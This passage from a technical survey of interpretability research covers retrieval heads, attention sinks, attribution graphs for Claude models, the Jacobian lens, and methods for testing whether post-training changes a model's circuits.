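A fixed list of retrieval heads is an average, so it can hide changes in which heads retrieve at each step. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded these changes while the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote its answers. On average, 13 of its 1,024 heads retrieved at a given step, but 238 did at some point, and the sets for consecutive tokens had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.28. Masking the heads that were retrieving at each step hurt accuracy far more than masking the same number from the fixed list, partly because the first group was chosen using a trial run that had already shown those heads attending to the right token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and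 Re-ranking* (2025) notes that retrieval scores count only exact copying, so they can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning.

### Heads that rest on the first token

Wu and colleagues found that when a model made up an answer instead of retrieving the needle, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, as attention heads commonly do. A token that draws a lot of attention but has little meaning is called an attention sink, and it is usually the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received almost 80% of all attention on a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. The share of heads that gave it an average weight of more than 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the largest.

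The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one even when the prompt contains nothing relevant to the head, so the weight has to go somewhere harmless. The first token is convenient because every later position can read from it, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that its value vectors are unusually small. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token the smallest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere.

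If heads use attention sinks to do nothing, a head with another way to do nothing shouldn't need one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model that must do nothing until a trigger appears has to put nearly all its attention on a fixed token. A model whose attention weights don't have to add up to one can solve the same task without a sink. The prediction also holds in larger models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sink once the developers added a gate that could shrink each head's output.

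Barbero and colleagues also argue that idle heads are useful because they limit how much information heads blend between positions. Too much blending over many layers makes the vectors at different positions alike. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the vectors at other positions far more when the initial token was missing. Small models that they trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. This account is compatible with the softmax one because a head can be idle by attending to the first token, and deep models with long prompts benefit from having many idle heads.

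A sink can still contribute to a head's output, however. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors point slightly against those of other tokens. When they shrank these vectors towards zero in Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small, irrelevant weights. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models that look the same on an attention map. One adds almost nothing, while the other sends the same information to every position. So a head that attends mostly to the first token is probably inactive on that prompt, but the size of its output is better evidence than its attention pattern.

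### Parsing a sentence

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model must connect the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". Earlier work found heads whose attention follows such grammatical relations, but no single head that does so for all relations. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) argues that most of this work shows only that models contain grammatical information, not that they use it. Models may also lack a single mechanism for subject-verb agreement, since the circuits that Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced depended on the sentence template.

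Hanna and Mueller ran a causal study of garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed. If "was" follows, "the bill" is the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was law". They compared the probabilities of these continuations in two base models, Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B, and looked for the features that caused the difference. Many features in the later layers of Pythia were grammatical, such as detectors for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Others detected only particular words, such as "the".

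Pythia gave the comma a higher probability than "was". Hanna and Mueller then turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". This made "was" more probable than the comma, whereas changing the same number of random features had no effect. On the unaltered sentences, features for both readings were active at once, so the model was representing both structures.

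The causal evidence is good for these features but not for a complete circuit. The two circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48, where 1 is ideal, so they left out a lot that mattered. The features also seem to have limited use. Gemma could answer questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled" with 71% to 83% accuracy, but changing its grammatical features had little effect on the answers, which depended more on features that favoured "Yes" or "No". Because of causal masking, the parse was still available when the question came, but the model mostly didn't use it.

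### Why a head attends where it does

The query and key behind an attention score are both linear functions of the residual stream (apart from a rescaling step). Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study from Anthropic, use this to explain individual scores. They first write the stream at each position as a sum of features, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. If feature *m* has strength *f_m* and direction *u_m* at the reading position, and feature *n* has strength *g_n* and direction *u_n* at the position it reads from, the score is

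$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_m\sum_n f_m\,g_n\,(u_mW_Q)\cdot(u_nW_K)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so a researcher can sort the pairs by size and read off the largest.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's assistants, the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", but answered "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". Two sets of heads at the position of the colour word read from "banana". The pair yellow and banana raises the attention score of "concordance" heads, and the pair red and banana lowers it. The reverse is true for "discordance" heads. The concordance heads pass on a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and the discordance heads pass on one for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour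 of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

Suppose the yellow-banana pair adds 3 to a concordance head's score and the red-banana pair subtracts 3. Replacing "yellow" with "red" then lowers the score by 6. Because softmax is exponential, the weight on "banana" relative to any other position falls by a factor of about 400 if the other scores stay the same.

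Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries only. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

The method also shows that induction can involve more than matching a repeated token. When Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys, the model predicted generic aunt names. This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that those heads had been compensating.

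The method explains attention scores but not the attention pattern. A head may attend to "banana" because other positions have low scores, and a researcher still has to find such cases by hand. (The ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues accounts for this competition.) Kamath and colleagues' method also leaves out position, so it can't yet explain why a head would attend to the most recent of several aunts. Its features never capture the whole residual stream, so some of the computation stays hidden. In a multiple-choice example, the researchers could see heads attending to a "correct answer" feature, but not much of how the model had identified that answer. All their examples come from a post-trained assistant whose base model is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the concordance heads existed before post-training.

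## Features active before the first word of the answer

Attention heads move information between positions, but MLPs compute much of that information. To explain how an MLP responds to a combination such as "opposite" and "hot", a researcher has to divide its activity into parts with recognisable meanings. The obvious candidates are its neurons, the individual numbers it produces after applying its first matrix and the nonlinear function.

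### Why single neurons are poor units

A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic built networks small enough to study superposition in full.

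Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the neurons have the values 1 and 0. The dot products of these values with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two concepts are both present, the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because a value of −0.5 on the first neuron in this example could mean either the second concept or the third.

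Researchers recover features from a finished model by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The autoencoder learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, and training rewards it for reconstructing the vector accurately and for using few directions at a time. These directions are the features, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

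A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how the next MLP computes with it. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

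Here *x* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a* lists the strengths of that layer's features, and *ŷ* is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

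Letting features write to many layers shortens the chains of features to trace. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while cross-layer transcoders used only features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the original model takes.

### Building an attribution graph

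An attribution graph shows which features led to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features and keep its attention heads. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and freeze the replacement's attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in that run.
3. At each layer and position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, as an error term.
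4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term adds to each later feature and to the output logits.
5. Prune the parts with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms make the replacement's output identical to the original's on this prompt. Without them and the frozen values, the replacement is much less accurate. In an 18-layer test model, its top next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts, though the test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

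Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct effects between features linear, so they can be added up. If *a_s* is the strength of a source *s* and *w* is the weight of its connection to a target *t*, the edge between them and the target's total input are

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a connection of weight 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 6. If a "state" feature adds 2 and an error term adds 1, the Texas feature's total input is 9. Dallas accounts for two thirds of that, and the error term leaves one ninth unexplained.

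The method prunes nodes according to their influence on the output. It converts the sizes of each node's inputs into shares that add up to one, multiplies the shares along each path to the output, and adds the products. If Dallas supplies 67% of the input to Texas, Texas supplies 50% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature supplies 60% of the input to the logit, the influence of Dallas along this path is 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 20%. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the simple diagrams that researchers publish summarise much larger graphs.

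The last step is necessary because the replacement model can reach the same output as the original by a different mechanism. Researchers typically set a group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of its normal strength, then record how other features and the output change. The check is coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues change whole groups at once, try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also freeze the attention patterns, so the check can't detect effects that work by changing where heads attend.

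### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the model both identifies the state before recalling its capital and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that favours naming a capital. This group and the Texas features together activate features that favour "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

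Suppressing features in the original model had the effects the graph predicts. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led it to give an answer that wasn't a capital.

In a more specific swap experiment, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so later parts of the network must use the state features to find a capital. For swaps to places that aren't US states, the new features had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into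 this circuit. The experiment doesn't measure how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute on an ordinary run.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

The Dallas prompt calls for a one-word answer. A rhyming couplet better tests how far ahead prompt processing reaches, because the rhyme comes at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

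The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the newline after the first line, before the model began the second. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

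Steering the rhyme features in the carrot poem worked only at the newline. The features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words. But where they did find such features, processing the prompt had already narrowed the candidates for a word several tokens ahead.

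### Known names and the default answer

Haiku completes the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a guess, since Batkin is not a known athlete. When a user asks in chat format which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

The graph for the chat version contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group directly, so it is on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the group. The model therefore declines by default and doesn't need to detect that it lacks an answer.

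When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-name and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made Haiku respond with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan, and many of these experiments required features to be far stronger than normal. The circuit Lindsey and colleagues describe is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

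This mechanism may also explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Apparently, recognising the name was enough to switch off the default of declining, even though Haiku couldn't recall a paper.

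### Where the graphs fail

These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The cases are good evidence that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not that they are common.

Some failures come from the error terms, which have effects but no explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

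Freezing the attention patterns removes another part of the explanation. When Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why heads attended to it, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to the letter of the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

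Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. The researchers could see how Jordan's name suppressed the "can't answer" group only because they already knew about that group from the Batkin prompt. And the features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. So two prompts can seem to use different mechanisms because the transcoder has split one concept into many features.

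The replacement model can respond to changes differently from the original. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew in later layers, so short connections in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

Later work has partly fixed the attention problem. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method of splitting attention scores that adds information to attribution graphs about why the model attends where it does. In the same month, Anthropic published a toy model of how transcoders can go wrong and a new transcoder design called a sparse mixture of linear transforms.

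### Which representations a model can report and reason with

An attribution graph includes every kind of active feature, from the spelling of a word to a planned rhyme. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) examines which of a model's representations the model can put into words and use in further reasoning. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

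Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no transcoder. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change to the residual stream *x* at position *t* would affect the final layer's vector *z* at the same and later positions *t′*, and averages this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_{\ell}=\text{average of }\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\text{ over all prompts and all pairs } t\le t'$$

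Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then by the unembedding gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Each token has its own direction at each layer, and the J-space is the set of vectors that combine a few of these directions. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, about 25 directions were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its activations.

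To test whether the model uses this small part when it reports what it is thinking of, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer". When they swapped the activation's "soccer" and "rugby" components and changed nothing else, it answered "Rugby". Because the lens is defined by effects on output, some link between these components and the model's answers is expected. The researchers therefore also took concept representations found without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part, 6% to 7% of the variance, moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. The outside part did so in 5%, even though both parts were scaled to the same size.

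The same approach gives a second test of two-step reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readout of its middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues also changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light", and the word before it changed from "coming" to "morning". The Dallas and rhyme findings therefore don't depend on the transcoder.

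Much of a model's processing doesn't use the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the accompanying question. The model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readout in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the readout would wrongly conclude that both tasks depended on "Spanish" being in the J-space.

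The instruction also affects what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the same passage followed either a request to predict its next word or a question about that word's part of speech. The next word was an adjective, and the model correctly predicted one. But "adjective" appeared in the readout, at three positions in the passage, only when the model was asked about the part of speech. The model used the information in both cases but put it in a reportable form only when the task required it.

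Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero in the most severe version of the experiment. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the J-space.

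The lens covers only concepts that have a single-token name. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts from later layers. It also doesn't show how the model arrived at a concept, as an attribution graph can. But it takes little enough compute for others to use. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models and shows "spiders" at the top of the readout when the open model Qwen answers the spider question.

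Gurnee and colleagues also compared a production model with its own base model. The base model already used a J-space for reasoning, but post-training changed what appeared there while the model read the user's message. In one prompt, a user says that they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain is gone. At the word "is" in the remark about the pain, the post-trained model's readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's readout included "pain", "now" and "feels", although the two models gave similar answers. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy also appeared more strongly in the post-trained model before its turn began. These readouts come from small sets of prompts, and as the Spanish example shows, only a swap at those positions could establish whether the answer depends on them.

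## What would count as post-training editing a circuit

Almost every activation in a model differs at least slightly after post-training. If any difference counted as an edit, post-training would edit every circuit, and claiming that it edited a particular one would be uninformative. A useful claim has to specify what changed, and an experiment has to be able to refute it.

### Six kinds of change

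Given the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", a model can copy "basketball" from the prompt or recall "soccer" from pretraining. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts like this one, on which "context heads" favour the answer in the prompt and "memory heads" favour the remembered one. Base models usually repeat the false statement, but their instruction-tuned versions usually don't. Post-training could cause that difference in at least six ways.

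| Kind of change | In the example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reweighting | The model processes the prompt as before but gives "basketball" a lower score at the end | The new scoring works equally well on the base model's activations | Moving activations from the prompt positions between models moves the answer |
| Gating | The same context heads copy "basketball" more weakly | Strengthening those heads brings back the old answer | Other heads now matter, or changing the strength has no effect |
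| Trigger change | The context heads now act only on some prompts, such as those that give evidence | The same circuit works in both models, but on different prompts | The circuit acts on the same prompts in both |
| Rewiring | Different heads copy "basketball", or the same heads get their information from different components | The base model's circuit fails in the post-trained model | The base model's circuit still produces the behaviour |
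| Bypass | The context heads write "basketball" at full strength, and a later component cancels it | Removing the later component brings back the old answer | The context heads' own output has weakened |
| New component | A head that had no part in the task now detects the contradiction | The head matters in the post-trained model and can't do this job in the base model | The base model has the same head in reserve |

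Several of these changes can happen at once, and some are hard to tell apart. If the component that cancels "basketball" is in the final layers at the last position, the change is both a bypass and something close to output reweighting. A head that looks new may also have been a backup in the base model. A researcher can test this by removing the base model's main heads and checking whether that head takes over.

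### Comparing lists of heads and edges

The cheapest test ranks the heads in each model by their importance for a task and compares the tops of the two lists. Head overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two top-ten lists that share eight heads contain 12 different heads in total, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in the Messi experiment, has 672 heads. Two lists of ten chosen at random from those would share 10 × 10 / 672 = 0.15 heads on average, and would share eight about twice in a quadrillion tries.

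Edge overlap applies the same formula to the most important connections. Pandere and colleagues combine both measures with the change in behaviour, measured by how often the model follows the false statement. They decided in advance to treat overlap above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low.

| Head overlap | Edge overlap | Change in behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | No change |
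| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating with rewired edges |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

With top-ten lists, "high" means at least eight shared heads and "low" means at most four. The table has no row for values in between. Pandere and colleagues classified all three of their model pairs as gating, though the edge overlap of two pairs was between "low" and "high".

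"Gating" is a broader category in this table than in the list of six. Trigger change and output reweighting would also leave the same heads at the top while behaviour shifts, and so might a bypass. The lists record that a head matters, but not on which prompts it acts or what it copies. High head overlap is therefore good evidence against rewiring at the level of heads, but it can't separate the other explanations. (Pandere and colleagues also strengthened and suppressed the heads, which is better evidence for gating than the table.)

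Low overlap can be misleading too. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of which object is in which box. They found a circuit of 72 heads in the base model Llama-7B and one of 175 heads in a version fine-tuned on arithmetic. The larger circuit contained nearly all of the smaller one. Even if it had contained every head, the overlap would be only 72/175, or 0.41, although fine-tuning had removed no heads from the circuit.

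The result also depends on how many top-ranked edges are compared. For the Qwen models in the Messi experiment, edge overlap was 0.67 among the top ten edges, 0.39 among the top 50 and 0.35 among the top 1,000. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing these numbers could pick one that supported the conclusion they wanted, so Pandere and colleagues fixed theirs at 50.

Ties between heads can distort the comparison even more. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small models to write steps of logic proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' top-ten lists of heads had an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which favoured the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random,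 the overlap fell to 0.03.

### Running one model's circuit in the other

A list of important heads doesn't show whether the base model's circuit still works after post-training, but a researcher can test this by keeping the circuit's heads in the post-trained model and ablating all the others. The arithmetic-tuned model of Prakash and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.82 on the box task, and 0.73 with only the base circuit's 72 heads intact. The old circuit recovered 0.73/0.82, or 89%, of the tuned model's performance, while random sets of 72 heads recovered almost nothing. This rules out wholesale rewiring, but new components could supply the rest.

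This percentage can fall even when the circuit improves. In the base model, the same 72 heads had an accuracy of 0.66 and recovered 100%. After training, their accuracy rose but the percentage fell, because the whole model improved more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the same ratio but also compares each head's importance before and after training, and labels the head preserved, amplified or weakened.

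### Exchanging parts between models

The remaining tests copy activations from one model into the other while both process the same prompt. In cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, the researcher replaces one component's output in the base model with the post-trained model's. If the base model then behaves like the post-trained one, its later layers could already use the new signal, so training didn't need to change them for this behaviour. *Representational Inertia* (2026) does the reverse, putting the base model's activations into a fine-tuned model at one layer and testing whether the old behaviour returns.

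Patching an activation doesn't show where the change began, since a head may only pass on a signal that changed in an earlier layer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copy a component's weights as well. They score both exchanges by how much of the gap between the models they close:

$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from post-trained})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{post-trained})-F(\text{base})}$$

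*F* can be any measure of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues use the similarity between an internal vector and a direction that stands for following the instruction. Suppose *F* is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the post-trained one. Copying a head's output from the post-trained model into the base model raises *F* to 0.5, which closes 75% of the gap. Copying the head's weights instead raises it only to 0.22, which closes 5%. The head is then mostly passing on a change from earlier layers. If copying the weights also closed 75%, the change would be in the head itself.

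A failure to close the gap is harder to interpret. Some models share key and value matrices among several heads, so Sun and colleagues copy only a head's query and output matrices and would miss a change in the shared ones. A copied head may also depend on changes elsewhere that the researcher didn't copy. Gupta and colleagues found that restoring the base weights of a few hint-following heads hardly affected behaviour. They also copied a block of early layers to confirm that copied weights could affect it.

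Gupta and colleagues also ran one checkpoint with the attention patterns that another had produced on the same prompt. They swapped the patterns in six layers and left all other computation alone. This separates a change in where heads attend from a change in what they copy. It can't show whether a pattern changed because of the head's own query and key matrices or because of the vectors that reached the head. Disturbing any six layers might also change the answer, so the test needs random sets of layers for comparison.

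Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, exchanges much larger parts. The experiment divides a base model and a post-trained one about 60% of the way through their layers and runs all four combinations of early and late parts. It takes the first position where the two models prefer different tokens. *Y* is the logit of the post-trained model's token minus that of the base model's token. With B for base, P for post-trained and the early part written first, the quantity of interest is

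$$C=\left[Y(P,P)-Y(P,B)\right]-\left[Y(B,P)-Y(B,B)\right]$$

Each bracket is the effect of switching to the post-trained late layers. The early layers are post-trained in the left bracket and base in the right. If post-training only reweighted outputs, the switch should have the same effect in both, and *C* should be near zero.

For OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama 3.1 8B, *C* was near zero on mathematics prompts. Its late layers added 3.43 logits when run after the base model's early layers and 3.28 when run after its own. But over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the late layers added 0.76 logits after base early layers and 2.44 after post-trained ones. Most of their effect therefore depended on changes in earlier processing, which is evidence against pure output reweighting. A *C* near zero is weaker evidence for pure output reweighting, because the late part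 includes about 40% of the layers, enough to contain changed circuits.

Zhou also found that models can learn to give the same answers through different internal changes. Two sets of fine-tuned models learned to give the same answers in the same formats, such as JSON. One set was trained on prompts that requested the format in ordinary words, and the other on prompts that used an invented code. Both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but compared with training on ordinary words, training on the codes raised *C* by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B.

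### Two hard cases

In the earlier example "The opposite of hot is", a head put a weight of 0.78 on "hot". Suppose post-training doesn't change the head's matrices, but an earlier layer now sends a different vector to "is", and this raises the score of "opposite" from 1 to 4. The weight on "hot" falls to 0.26, and the weight on "opposite" rises to 0.70. Has post-training edited the circuit?

Post-training hasn't edited the head, but a circuit includes connections, so whether the circuit has been edited depends on where the change began. If an earlier component of the circuit now writes a different signal, post-training has edited the circuit, but at that component rather than where the attention pattern changed. If the new signal comes from outside the circuit, for example from a component that registers the chat format, and the same signal would redirect the head in the base model too, the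 circuit is intact and only its trigger has changed. Copying the head's weights would have no effect in either case, so to tell them apart the researcher has to trace the signal back or find a prompt that makes the base model's head attend to "opposite". Gupta and colleagues' hint-following heads seem to be a real case of altered attention without an important change in the heads' weights.

Suppose the two models' circuits have the same heads and 100 edges each, but share only 50 of those edges. The edge overlap is then 50/150, or 0.33, just above the "low" band. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched repeatedly within the same model, on the same kind of input, and found circuits that worked almost interchangeably, with average overlaps from 0.80 in the smallest model down to 0.39 in the largest. In a model like the largest one, an overlap of 0.33 would therefore be weak evidence of any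 change.

A better test is to run each model with only the other model's 100 edges. If both models still do the task about as well as with their own circuits, the different edges don't amount to a different mechanism. If both fail, rewiring is the likely explanation. The test must cut all other edges, including those that leave the selected heads, because otherwise two circuits with the same heads could pass however different their edges were. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, leaving those edges in place raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

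### How much difference is noise

The baseline for comparing two models' circuits is the overlap between circuits found in one model on different samples of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new samples from a set of prompts and repeated the circuit search on each. The average edge overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average edge overlap is at least 0.8.

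Suppose two samples of prompts give an overlap of 0.58 in the base model and 0.60 in the post-trained one. Then an overlap of 0.55 between the models is little evidence of a change. If the overlap within each model were 0.90, the same 0.55 would be strong evidence that something had changed, though not necessarily the mechanism.

Pandere and colleagues compare their results with random lists instead. This comparison establishes that the two models share important heads and edges. But repeated searches in one model might also give edge overlaps near 0.39 or 0.54, so these values don't establish that the wiring changed.

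A researcher also can't reuse the baseline from another task. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits when they reworded prompts, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher found almost no overlap between the circuits for some sentence templates.

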